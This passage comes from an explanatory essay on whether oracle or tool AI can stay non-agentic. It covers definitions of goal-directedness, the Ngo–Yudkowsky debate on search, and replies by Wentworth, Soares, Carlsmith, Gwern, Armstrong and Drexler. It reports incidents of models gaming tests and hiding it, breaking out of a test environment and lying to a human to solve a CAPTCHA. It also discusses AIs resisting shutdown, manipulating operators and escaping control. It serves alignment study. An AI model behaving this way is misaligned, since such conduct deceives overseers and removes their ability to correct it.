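MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier state of the world, it scores at least as high for goals about the earlier state as for goals about the later outcome. In their example, an agent with goals about next week must also show goals about tomorrow. Testers can therefore sometimes find evidence of a long-term goal without watching a system for months.

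However, the score depends heavily on what the testers choose to measure. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the highest possible score for goals about its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell them little. If the testers overlook the goal a system is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. They must also be able to run different behaviours in the system's environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems. These problems limit what tests of goal-directedness on current models can establish.

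### Six cases

The table applies each approach to the same six systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat, and Yudkowsky discusses the cat. Most of the other entries apply a definition to a system that its authors did not rate. The text predictor is a language model that has only been pretrained, and the research assistant is a language model that issues commands to a computer and reads the results.

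| Case | Does a goal help to predict it? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | MEG score | Selection or control? | Does it search over outcomes in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but a simple rule works as well | Not alone; yes together with its designers | High for room temperature | Control | Hardly at all |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, if someone updates the rules in its program | High for winning | Selection of each move, control of the game | Strong search, confined to the board |
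| Cat hunting a mouse | Yes | Yes, by learning | High for catching mice | Mostly control | Yes, in a limited way |
| Theorem prover | Yes, for finding proofs | Yes, if someone changes the axioms it uses | High for valid proofs | Selection | Strong search, confined to mathematics |
| Text predictor | Only the goal of predicting text | Generally not after training | Zero for the training text; uninformative for its own output | Not clearly either | Little visible search |
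| Research assistant with a computer | Yes, for finishing its task | Often, because it reads the results of its actions | Depends on what testers measure | Both | Yes, with varying strength |

The two formal definitions disagree most sharply about the thermostat. A thermostat that always switches the heater correctly scores 0.69 for each decision, the same as the mouse that never misses the cheese. But it fails the adaptation test. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would choose wrongly every time, and without the optional minus sign it would still score 0.69. The definitions disagree in a similar way about the rock, which gets the top score for blocking the pipe if an observer treats its size as a decision. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations a system actually meets, and suggest that changing the situation, as Kenton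 and colleagues do, might separate true goals from coincidental ones.

They object that the adaptation test requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", meaning the rules by which one thing affects another. The same mouse and cheese can appear in a diagram with or without those labels, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the labelled version. Kenton and colleagues accept a related point, that whether something counts as a decision or an objective depends on which variables the model includes.

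Whether a system is an agent can depend on what counts as part of it. The text predictor and the research assistant may run on the same frozen network. Alone, the network does not adjust to the effects of its predictions. When a program feeds the results of each command back into the network, the combination can switch methods when one fails. By the adaptation test, the combination may then be an agent even though the network alone is not. Developers can therefore turn a predictor into something like an agent without changing its weights.

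Kenton and colleagues describe a similar mistake in analyzing a common design for reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, forecasts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, takes the action with the best forecast. The critic's objective is to forecast accurately, so an analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the reward. Treating the two components as one agent, or as two agents with different objectives, avoids the mistake. An oracle whose advice people always follow could mislead an analyst in the same way.

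The definitions mostly agree about a theorem prover, but people who agree entirely about how it works may still disagree about whether to call it an agent. The prover searches strongly and has a goal. Yudkowsky stressed that human mathematics is very much about goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He nevertheless thought that developers could plausibly build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not agentic, because the part that directs its search might be powerful enough without being reflective, though he allowed that this might turn out to be wrong.

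Some participants in the debate conclude that nobody yet knows how to distinguish agents from other systems. They compare the question of why some pieces of matter seem to want things, while others just follow a path, to the question of what separates life from non-life, and they think a precise answer is many scientific discoveries away. Others think people can make progress without a precise answer. Two people who disagree about whether a system acts as if it wants things could let a panel of judges decide, and leave the unclear cases unresolved.

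## The argument that finding a solution already takes goal-directed search

Yudkowsky objected to tool AI in 2012, arguing that a planner has to do most of its work before it has anything to display. In 2021 he made a similar argument to Ngo, who hoped that an AI could solve intellectual problems, including alignment, without pursuing goals in the world. If the danger comes from the search for an answer, a system that only writes down the answer it finds is already dangerous.

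Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this over two long conversations without setting it out in steps. One way to reconstruct it is as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A complete solution to alignment is very hard to find.
2. Systems solve very hard problems by searching strongly through possible outputs for those with the right results.
3. A search strong enough for this problem will be general, so it will not stay within one subject.
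4. A general search finds harmful routes to a high score as readily as harmless ones.
5. Therefore the danger is present even if the system only writes its answer down.

Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything in the dialogue his main argument or key point. He said that his arguments depend on what the other person doubts, and that he talked so much about search because people kept getting stuck on it. He also objected when Ngo's summaries turned his claims into statements about what is impossible. He thinks very little is necessary for every possible design, and that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. His premises are about what happens by default in the systems that developers are likely to build first, in a hurry and with methods like today's.

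### From a hard task to a strong search

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that alignment isn't easy, but they disagree about how much of it an AI would have to solve by itself. Richard Ngo suggested training agents to output only a short, high-level description of a plan, which would leave little room for anything harmful. Yudkowsky replied that he could write a very safe program of that kind himself, which would print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He thought the danger depended on how hard a system had to work to find its output, however short the output was. If people could carry out a brief plan that would save the world, he asked, why had nobody already thought of it? He argued that either the system had to understand many complicated things to find the plan, or the plan would not work.

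That reply is weaker against proposals to automate research gradually. People may lack an answer because finding it takes more ordinary work than they have time for. Leike's minimal helper, which works faster than experts and tries many ideas in parallel, would help with that work even if a good researcher could do every step. The first premise is most plausible when the AI has to deliver the whole solution at once.

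The second premise is that hard problems take goal-directed search. Yudkowsky calls selecting outputs by their outcomes "consequentialism", a usage unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. He argued that because the world is complicated, even a simple goal can require very complicated outputs. A government that does not trust its officials can give them rules instead of goals, but the rulebook would need an unmanageable number of instructions of the form "if you observe this, do that" to do as well as an official who works out what would help in each situation. Searching for what would help replaces all those rules. Yudkowsky saw signs of such a search in anything that reaches the same result from different starting points, as people do when they find food in many different environments.

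Ngo's counterexample was GPT-3, a language model that could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He said he would have been much less optimistic if developers had needed to train models to act in complex environments before the models could reason. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 worked by combining a great many shallow, memorised patterns, and suspected that merely enlarging such networks would not produce a true AGI. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and the moderator of the conversations, admitted that GPT had surprised him, but still predicted that shallow patterns would not be enough to save or destroy the world.

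Language models have since become far more capable than GPT-3, Ngo's example, but partly through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that worried him. Their progress therefore doesn't show how capable language models could have become without it.

### Red cars and blue cars

A strong search might still stay within one subject, as a chess engine's does, but Yudkowsky did not expect this. In a discussion with Ngo, he used a comparison in which driving red cars stood for designing molecular machines, and driving blue cars stood for understanding and manipulating people. He said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is not close to driving blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common that whatever training finds for one will nearly work for the other. Developers could try to train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, he argued, but they could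 not make it unable to drive them just by leaving blue cars out of its training.

The reason to expect this overlap is that a hard problem contains many smaller ones. Yudkowsky thought training would usually find patterns that work for many of them before it found a separate trick for each, and that those patterns would carry over to other subjects. As evidence, he pointed to human evolution. Natural selection favored our ancestors for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains later let humans build nuclear power plants, even though selection had never favored the ability to build them.

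Ngo thought that human evolution was a special case. A genome can pass on very little of what parents know, so each child has to learn almost everything again, and this rewards general learning. Neural networks do not face that constraint. Human evolution also rewarded people directly for gaining power over others, whereas training on mathematics or science does not. Yudkowsky accepted the point about genomes. Ngo then considered an AI that designs molecular machines, and proposed comparing the extra reward it would get from starting to model people with the extra reward it would get from becoming better at design. If becoming better at design earned much more reward, training would be unlikely to produce a manipulator. Yudkowsky replied that humans did not acquire their abilities by being rewarded for each one. Ngo answered that this was true only because every human generation had to learn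 afresh, and they did not pursue the point further.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that a narrow system can solve some problems that once seemed to need a much more general one. Yudkowsky said that people could perhaps use a successor to AlphaFold to design molecular machines safely if the task took only the same kind of thinking, which he did not believe. But he granted that shallow patterns might add up to a system that designs such machines without learning enough to notice the people around it, and he called this one of the more plausible miracles anyone could specify in advance.

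Alignment research itself requires some understanding of how people can be deceived. For example, an AI that designs a test for scheming has to consider how a scheming system would pass it.

### The space of plans that would work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, supports the fourth premise with an argument that doesn't mention agents. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases a conversation in which Wentworth made the argument to him.

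Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans would fail. He claims that most of those that would succeed involve gaining resources and power, because these help with almost anything, and that most ways of gaining power are bad for people. He reasons that something that pursues a goal effectively is fairly simple to specify, while human values take a great deal of information to specify, so few of the plans will happen to respect them. This problem exists before anyone chooses a plan or acts on one, so an honest oracle that returns a plan from near the top of the list is likely to return a harmful one. Wentworth suspects that people who would ask an oracle for a hundred plans expect about half to be reasonable because they underestimate how many possible plans there are.

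Ngo replied in the comments that the same argument could be made about winning at chess, where it plainly fails. Real chess programs search only through positions on the board. Another commenter imagined an oracle that also knew about the outside world and had to find the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It might advise the player to first ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that the player knew about an affair there and would lose on purpose.

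The risk therefore depends on which options the search covers and how it scores them. One comment under Raemon's post describes an extremely strong search that looks harmless. With unlimited computing power, someone could simulate every arrangement of about a hundred atoms to find the smallest that works as an OR gate, a basic part of a computer. The simulation contains only the atoms and a vacuum, so no arrangement could score well by influencing anyone. If the search covered much larger arrangements, it might find one that contained a computer running an AI.

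A further comment applies this to cancer. If an AI's only output is a mixture of chemicals to inject into a patient, ordinary drugs make up far more of the options than tiny robots that seize power and then do medical research. Such robots would technically count as a cure, but they would need an enormous number of coordinated parts. If the AI's output is a program that runs on a server, the program has to gain some influence over the outside world before it can treat anyone, and gaining more is then a much shorter step. By this standard, alignment is one of the bad cases, because people would follow a training recipe on a large number of computers to build a powerful AI.

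A commenter pointed out a problem with Wentworth's phrase "most of the plans". For every plan to build a powerful goal-seeking system and give it the problem, another plan spells out each step the system would have taken. The commenter suggested "most *simple* plans" instead. This change is reasonable, since a short plan is usually easier to find than a very long one, but it makes the claim a different one. Which plans a trained system will reach first depends on its training, and can't be determined from a list of all plans.

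Another commenter asked why it should matter that good plans are rare. Picking out one plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits of information, or 7 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers, and picking out one in ten billion takes about 33. If people can recognise good plans, they could train a model to imitate their judgement and then search for plans that the model rates highly. A critic replied that if one plan in 100 million were good and each took ten hours to judge, people would need about 100,000 years to find one good example. The commenter answered that people could learn from near misses. Researchers had already trained a system to perform a backflip by having people compare attempts and choose the better one, without waiting for a perfect attempt. The commenter agreed that 33 bits was far too optimistic and guessed that the real number was between 1,000 and 100,000, but saw no reason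 for the method to stop working as the number rose.

This is a fair answer on how to find rare plans, but the rarer good plans are, the more the judge's mistakes matter. Suppose there are 10<sup>50</sup> harmful plans for every good one, and the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. The approved plans will then include 10<sup>44</sup> harmful ones for each good one. If there were only a hundred harmful plans for each good one, the same judge would approve 10,000 good plans for every harmful one. Judges can check again or use other evidence, though this helps less if the second check tends to miss the same things as the first. Wentworth's argument explains why people would have to judge alignment proposals very accurately, but it doesn't settle whether they could.

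### A planner that only writes plans

Ngo's most direct challenge was to the conclusion. He asked Yudkowsky to consider a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at, without carrying them out.

Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans that people see. If training rewards plans that people approve, the system is still choosing outputs for their effect on readers, as he had said of readable explanations in 2012. Even if developers avoided this problem and got exactly the planner they wanted, he argued, its plans would still lead to high-scoring outcomes when people followed them. He compared asking for a planner that was not consequentialist to asking for "nonwet water". He thought the consequentialism was in the work of planning itself, so it would be there even if the plan came from a mindless device such as his outcome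 pump.

In his notes on the conversation, Soares gave the example of a plan for founding a company that would bring wealth and acclaim to almost anyone who followed it. To succeed so reliably, the plan would need ways to deal with whatever went wrong, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding competitors' weaknesses and putting pressure on them. He thought such a plan would be frightening wherever it came from.

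Soares compared a plan like this to a laser, in which all the light travels in the same direction. In a clumsy plan, the parts work against each other. For example, a plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges wastes an orange. A plan with no such waste looks as though a consistent preference guided it, though the argument doesn't determine what the preference is for. Soares thought this made it hard to keep control of the planner. A plan that corrects for every disturbance will tend to correct for people who try to stop it, and an exception for those people conflicts with everything else that makes the plan work.

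Ngo then changed the example so that people give the planner a goal and a description of a hypothetical situation, and it writes a plan that would achieve the goal there. This hypothetical planner is consequentialist in one sense, since its plans would work, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. In his later summary, Ngo defined consequentialism as having problem-solving skills and using them to choose actions that achieve goals, and the hypothetical planner has only the skills.

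Yudkowsky agreed that the description made sense and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He worried that training might not produce it. Natural selection favored reproduction without making humans care explicitly about spreading their genes, and in the same way, training on imaginary situations might not produce a system that cares only about imaginary situations. He also worried that a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary situation might do the same in the real one. Finally, someone could make the planner dangerous without changing anything inside it, by describing the real world to it as a hypothetical.

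Soares said some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed there was one, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being a dangerous agent. He meant that someone could type a single command to connect the planner's output to something that acts.

That remark shows how easily people could turn the planner into an agent, but not that the planner would turn itself into one, and a careful owner might never type the command. It is harder to avoid describing the real world to the planner, because people who want to solve alignment want a solution that works for the AI systems they are building. They could disguise some details or ask about a simplified case, but the plan will be less useful the more the imaginary situation differs from their own.

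Ngo next suggested that any plan might have one component that helps the people who carry it out and another that works against them, and that training could make the second much smaller. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and hoping to keep only the good one. Ngo agreed that nobody could cleanly separate the two, but asked whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He pointed out that moving around and thinking are not fundamentally different kinds of action in humans either, but evolution has produced a real division between them.

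Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never completed the thought. He also did not expect the AI to divide up its thinking the way people would. When Ngo later summarised him as saying that no training method could produce the tilt, Yudkowsky clarified that he meant the methods people would come up with first, in the few months or years before somebody else destroyed the world.

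If training can bias a system toward harmless routes at all, the fourth premise is too strong as it stands, because the search will no longer find harmful routes as readily as harmless ones. Yudkowsky answers that this may not help, since a strong search needs to find only one harmful route. In alignment research, though, the share of time a system spends thinking about harmful routes is a poor measure of danger. A good researcher may spend much of the day working out how an AI could manipulate people, in order to prevent it. The danger depends on whether those thoughts influence what the system writes, and in what direction.

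### From capability to motive

The four premises are mostly about capability. If they are true, an AI that can solve alignment can also find ways to deceive or overpower people, but the premises do not establish that it would use them. Yudkowsky's comparison also allows for an AI that would not, since a system that can drive blue cars might still refuse to.

People who worry about a powerful question-answerer have two kinds of accident in mind. In the first, the system returns a plan that harms whoever follows it. This can happen without any ill will, and Wentworth's argument applies to it directly. In the second, the system does something harmful while it is still working, such as breaking out of its computer to get more computing power. It would do this only if it treated its own situation as something it could change to get a better result, and the premises do not guarantee that it would.

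In 2023 Soares connected capability with motive by defining motive in terms of behaviour. In his sense, an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He did not claim that the AI feels desire. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

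Soares argued that wanting in this sense and success at long-horizon tasks are nearly the same thing. A long-horizon task takes many dependent steps, with obstacles that nobody can list in advance. A system that drifted towards a new target whenever something went wrong would rarely finish, while one that kept returning to its original target would behave as though it wanted to reach it. He thought the AIs of the time were poor at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting for the same reason, and he expected both to change together. He added that the target need not be the one developers trained for, just as humans evolved under pressure to reproduce and then invented birth control. A very capable AI with the wrong target would treat developers who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

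Some critics answered that the persistence might come from a separate program that keeps prompting the model to plan and act, rather than from the model itself. This does not refute Soares, because the combination still behaves as though it wants something. But it does affect how much control people have, since they can read, change or stop the program. One of these critics also gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AIs would write novels that readers preferred to a typical bookshop novel at least half the time, and was 85% confident that, if so, AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. However, a novel is a weak test of the claim, because writing one requires long-range planning but not dealing with unexpected obstacles in the world.

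A more damaging reply is that wanting can be conditional. A calculator reliably produces correct sums but has no preference about the world beyond them. Similarly, a model might pursue a goal persistently when its instructions set one and pursue nothing at other times. Soares's argument supports persistence within a task, but it does not show that a system will carry one goal from task to task or keep pursuing it after being told to stop. If the model's target is to do what its user currently asks, an instruction to stop changes the target rather than preventing the model from reaching it.

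People also search well without having fixed goals. A commenter under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* observed that someone cleaning the kitchen for five minutes will pursue that goal single-mindedly, but someone looking for a new job may want something different by the time they find one. It makes little sense to say that a person who becomes vegan at 31 always had a goal of eating meat until that age. A trained network's goals might change similarly. That would make a years-long scheme less likely, but it would not obviously make the system safer, because no one would know what its goals would become.

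### The book and Carlsmith's reply

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one. They say that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven and more like an agent, and that longer tasks require it to take more initiative. They cite measurements by the organisation METR, which found that the length of tasks AIs can complete had been growing exponentially. They add that companies are deliberately building agents because customers and investors want them.

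Their examples are systems that found unintended ways to do a task. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix tests that were not working. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of writing a general solution, and users reported that it hid this from them. GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. These cases support the claim that training for results produces behaviour nobody asked for. But all three systems could act through a computer or another person, and each was pursuing the task or score that people had set, so the cases are weaker evidence about a system that only answers questions, or about an AI with large plans of its own.

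Carlsmith criticised the book's central argument in the eighth essay of his series on solving the alignment problem. He was about to start a job at Anthropic, and said he spoke only for himself. He takes the argument to be that training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn high scores, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations.

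Carlsmith thinks AIs' drives may well be strange, but he is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares. Pretraining on human text gives models concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, so later training can attach motives to them. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. Ngo made the same point in 2021, when he suggested that an AI might learn obedience as a rough goal, about as strong as the human instinct to survive. Yudkowsky replied that optimising hard for one thing tends to produce a drive towards other things that merely go along with it in training. Carlsmith counters that when models had misbehaved so far, they were mostly pursuing goals that people could recognise, such as finishing the task. He also complains that people who count a model's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment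 is hard often do not count its good behaviour as evidence that alignment is easy.

Carlsmith's main reply, which does not depend on any of this, is that people should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely. He accepts that if an AI's long-term goals are even slightly wrong and it pursues them extremely hard, the result will be close to worthless for humans, so he concludes that people should not build AIs with such goals. Whether an AI follows instructions safely depends mostly on whether it is motivated to reject options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. These motives apply to actions instead of distant outcomes, like those of a person who will not lie even when a lie would help. They can be strange and imperfect, just as image classifiers can make mistakes that no human would and still be reliable enough to use. An AI's refusals only have to hold in the situations it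 actually meets where a dangerous option is available.

Carlsmith breaks down the choice to go rogue into four factors: how satisfied the AI is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the means of going rogue, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it would gain. The argument from search instead concerns whether the AI can find a way to go rogue that would work, and a very capable AI might find many such ways without taking any of them.

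Carlsmith concedes that capability and motive are not fully independent. If an AI has any long-term goals and is unwilling to use certain means, it may look for the nearest harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out, and a stronger search will find more such plans. It might also pretend to have good motives during training, or have motives that fail the first time the stakes are high. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work, but thinks that people who have to try it should move quickly to a safer arrangement.

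His reply fits an AI that acts in the world better than one that returns a solution to alignment. An agent can recognise that copying itself to another computer is forbidden, but a question-answering system only writes text, and whether a training recipe is harmful depends on what happens when people use it. A motive to be honest would still rule out deliberately presenting a bad recipe as a good one. But it would not protect people from the harmful plan in Wentworth's argument, which an AI could recommend without having noticed the harm.

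## Whether research can be done by answering questions alone

The argument about search assumes that a capable enough system could find a solution to alignment and write it down. But even a well-motivated system may be unable to do the research in one written answer. Scientists often cannot choose their third experiment until they have seen the results of the first two, and a system that answers one question and stops cannot learn the results of any experiment it proposes.

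### Four possible answers

Soares raised this problem in the discussion under Raemon's post. He considered what it would take to write a plan for a series of biological experiments so complete that nobody has to think while carrying it out. Like the government rulebook in Yudkowsky's comparison, such a plan must include instructions for every possible result. If the project takes 20 experiments with three possible results each, there are 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of results. The plan would have to specify about 1.7 billion experiments, although the project would run only 20.

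A computer could store a list that long, but Soares thought time would still be a problem. A surprising result often forces scientists to rethink their concepts. The planner would have to do that rethinking for every surprise that might happen, including working out the physics of worlds that do not exist. A person or program that chooses each step after seeing the last result only has to deal with the results that actually occur.

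Soares concluded that an oracle asked for a hard plan can return only four things:

1. It reports that it found no plan.
2. It runs out of memory or time.
3. It returns a plan that involves running a reasoner while the work goes on.
4. It asks people to feed it observations as they come in, and each time gives them only the next step, which by default they will not understand.

An oracle that returns either of the first two is useless. With the third, people have to align the reasoner. With the fourth, the oracle is steering the project, so people have to align the oracle. Soares thought the word "oracle" would only give them false comfort. He did not claim that every hard problem is like this. He thought it plausible that an enormous amount of fast trial and error could cure cancer, but he knew of no pivotal act that looked that easy.

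The size of the tree is weaker evidence than it seems, because a short rule can sometimes cover a huge number of branches. Someone who has to guess a number between one and a million, and hears "higher" or "lower" after each guess, faces about a million possible sequences of answers, but can handle them all by always guessing the middle of the remaining range. In the project with 20 experiments, if the right next step depended only on how often each result had occurred, not on the order, the 3.5 billion final sequences would reduce to 231 different totals. Soares's argument therefore needs the further premise that no short rule covers alignment research. That premise is plausible, since the most important surprises in research are often ones that nobody had listed as possible results.

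His third outcome is also less bad than it sounds if the reasoner is a group of people. For example, an oracle could propose hypotheses and experiments and leave the interpretation to human scientists. Nobody would have to build or align a new mind to carry out this plan. But the scientists must be able to do the thinking left to them, so the plan's value depends on how much of the thinking an oracle can do in advance.

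### The chess book

Soares had given chess as an example. He said that no oracle could list in advance every move to play, because even the tree of possible chess games is too large. Some readers doubted that this settled the matter and asked whether an oracle could write a book of ordinary length that would let a beginner beat the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen at least once.

One way to write the book would be to predict Carlsen's moves. If the oracle could do this perfectly, half a page of moves would be enough. Otherwise, it would have to look for sequences in which he has little choice. Even if each of his moves in a 40-move game were 98% predictable, the beginner would have only a 45% chance of the whole game going as predicted. Real openings are much less predictable. One reader used records of past games to follow the most common replies in a known opening, and found that the first six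 together had a probability of about 20%. Carlsen could also ruin the plan by deliberately playing an unusual move.

The other way would be to teach principles, such as capturing towards the centre of the board. A sceptic answered that a beginner still has to notice that a capture is available before following this advice, and has to decide what to do when two principles conflict. Carlsen does both faster and makes fewer mistakes. In the sceptic's experience, good chess books help people improve faster but do not make them better immediately.

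A defender of the book thought it was a mistake to judge the best possible book by the ones people had already written. Chess players think with concepts such as "pressure" and "development", each of which sums up many positions. An ideal book might introduce a hundred more and explain them so well that readers remember them without effort. Another reader pointed to work on machine teaching, which studies how much faster a learner improves when a teacher picks its examples. The sceptic had not known of these results and dropped the objection to better teaching materials. Soares also granted that an oracle might compress chess plans without including a full reasoner. He thought the important questions were how the plan had been compressed and what thinking was involved in following it.

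The sceptic saw that the example matters because an oracle that could safely write such a chess book might be able to write one that makes people much better at alignment research. Alignment researchers would have some advantages over the beginner. They could take months over a decision, and they would have no opponent trying to escape their predictions, except perhaps a scheming AI that they were studying. But although an oracle can in principle work out everything about chess from the rules, it cannot work out in the same way how a model that nobody has trained will behave. A book on alignment would therefore have to consist largely of methods, and people would still have to do the experiments.

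### Gathering information as a kind of action

If research requires experiments, a system that chooses them may do better than one that only receives the results. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern (2016) argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools for this reason. Gwern defines actions broadly, to include almost any choice that affects what a system learns or computes. A network can choose which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a question, and which examples to learn from during training. It can also design other networks and collect new data.

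Choosing each experiment in light of earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a system has to find the dose above which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs roughly a thousand results if the doses are picked at random, but only about ten if it can choose each dose after seeing the previous result, because it can then halve the remaining range every time. Gwern cites a general form of this finding for a simple learning problem, in which reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples when they are picked at random and log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them.

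In other cases, passive data may not contain the answer. A collection of random robot arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a system could not learn to grip from it. The system would have to try its best guess, see what happens and try again. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to about professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that never appeared in the human games.

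The essay also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always behave as a tool by taking no action except communicating, so having more options can't make it worse, provided it has enough data to learn when to leave them unused. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how much better the agent will be. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) cites earlier work showing that in some well-behaved problems, the gain from adapting to results as they arrive is limited to a constant or logarithmic factor. On such problems, people who carried out a fixed list of experiments from an oracle would lose only a limited amount by not adapting.

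Most of the actions Gwern describes are also not the kind that people worry about. A network that processes a blurred corner of a photograph a second time is not pursuing a goal in the outside world, and neither is a program that always tests the middle dose. The essay gives good reason to expect that systems which choose their own data and computation will outperform those that don't. It gives less reason to think that the same system must carry out the experiments it chooses, since a laboratory assistant can administer the dose.

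### Plans that turn the tool into an agent

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote a 2012 review of methods for controlling an oracle, argued that even a pure planner would push towards agency. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be far more capable than anything else the owner could use. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. This may not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

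A commenter objected that a person could tell the tool to do a limited task and stop. For example, a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would not create an agent that goes on making them. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan can still turn it into an agent, because an instruction to end the current calculation doesn't limit what happens afterwards.

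Armstrong's argument, like Wentworth's about plans for curing cancer, does not require the tool to want anything, although Armstrong sometimes writes as if the tool had wants. Owners could exclude plans that involve the tool, and they could reject a plan that openly called for giving it more autonomy. Excluding the indirect version would be harder, because people who get good advice tend to follow it. Armstrong claimed only that the argument holds in a simple imagined case, and said that finding out how far it extends to real cases would be a much longer project.

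If his argument is right, Soares's third outcome is more likely for alignment research. An oracle asked for the fastest way to solve alignment might well recommend giving a copy of itself a computer cluster and letting it run the experiments. That could be good advice, but people would have to decide whether to trust the copy before they had a solution to alignment.

### Letting people run the experiments

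People could instead accept the fourth outcome, ask the oracle which experiment to run, run it themselves, report the result and ask again. The project with 20 experiments then takes 20 questions instead of a plan with billions of branches. Unlike an agent connected to a laboratory, the oracle can't take a step that people refuse to take. They can ask for its reasons, put the same question to a different system, or stop.

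This takes time. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part took. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in an automated trading decision, no improvement to the program can make the decision more than twice as fast. Similarly, if people's work takes a fifth of the time in a research project, the project can become at most five times faster, however quickly the oracle thinks. An agent would also have to wait for experiments to finish, so the oracle's disadvantage is only the part of the delay that people add. That part may be small when each experiment means training a large model for weeks, but it would be very large in work made up of thousands of short coding steps.

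Human supervision may also get worse as the oracle improves. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the programs and picked among their suggestions. By around 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Researchers who follow an oracle's advice for long enough could likewise lose the ability to tell when it is wrong. They would still carry out each step, but the oracle would in effect be running the project, as in Armstrong's indirect plan.

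### Dividing research into bounded services

Another reply is that no single system has to run the project. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services instead of a single agent. In research, one service might suggest hypotheses, another might write code for a test, and a third might look for mistakes in the analysis. Each gets a bounded task and finishes when it has delivered its result, so none needs a goal that lasts as long as the project.

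A person or an AI still has to decide which service to use next and what to ask of it. If people decide, they add the same delays as before and must also notice connections between results that no single service has processed together. If an AI decides, it is doing the long-range planning that dividing the work into services was supposed to avoid. Bostrom had already objected that people could not build special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, partly because the tasks would change before they had finished. This matters less when one general model can perform many services, but then the limits on each service come from how people use the model rather than from what it can do.

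Research done in short steps can also neglect work that only becomes useful later. For example, a microscope reveals nothing about a cell until the microscope is built. Hassoon and Dredze study systems that choose each experiment by how much information it will yield per unit of cost within a fixed number of steps. If a useful instrument takes more steps to build than the system looks ahead, building it appears worthless, and any measurement that yields even a little information looks better.

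The loss from looking only a fixed number of steps ahead can be arbitrarily large. In the basic example, a system must determine whether a hidden answer is 0 or 1. It can take an unreliable reading at any time, or it can build an instrument in several stages and then read the answer exactly. Suppose each unreliable reading uses 1 unit of resources and is right 51% of the time. Reaching 99% confidence then takes about 5,600 readings on average. If the instrument takes four stages of 10 units each, plus 1 for the exact reading, the total is 41 units. A system that looks three steps ahead will never start building. Looking further ahead helps in this case, but any fixed limit fails when the instrument takes one more stage than the limit.

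Hassoon and Dredze do not claim that real science is usually like this, and their result does not cover a system that has learned to value instruments for their own sake. But alignment researchers do build instruments, such as tools for examining the inside of a network. They might never build these if they only asked an oracle which experiment would teach them most this week. Someone has to look further ahead than that, but a person could do it instead of the AI.

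### Rewarding foresight instead of results

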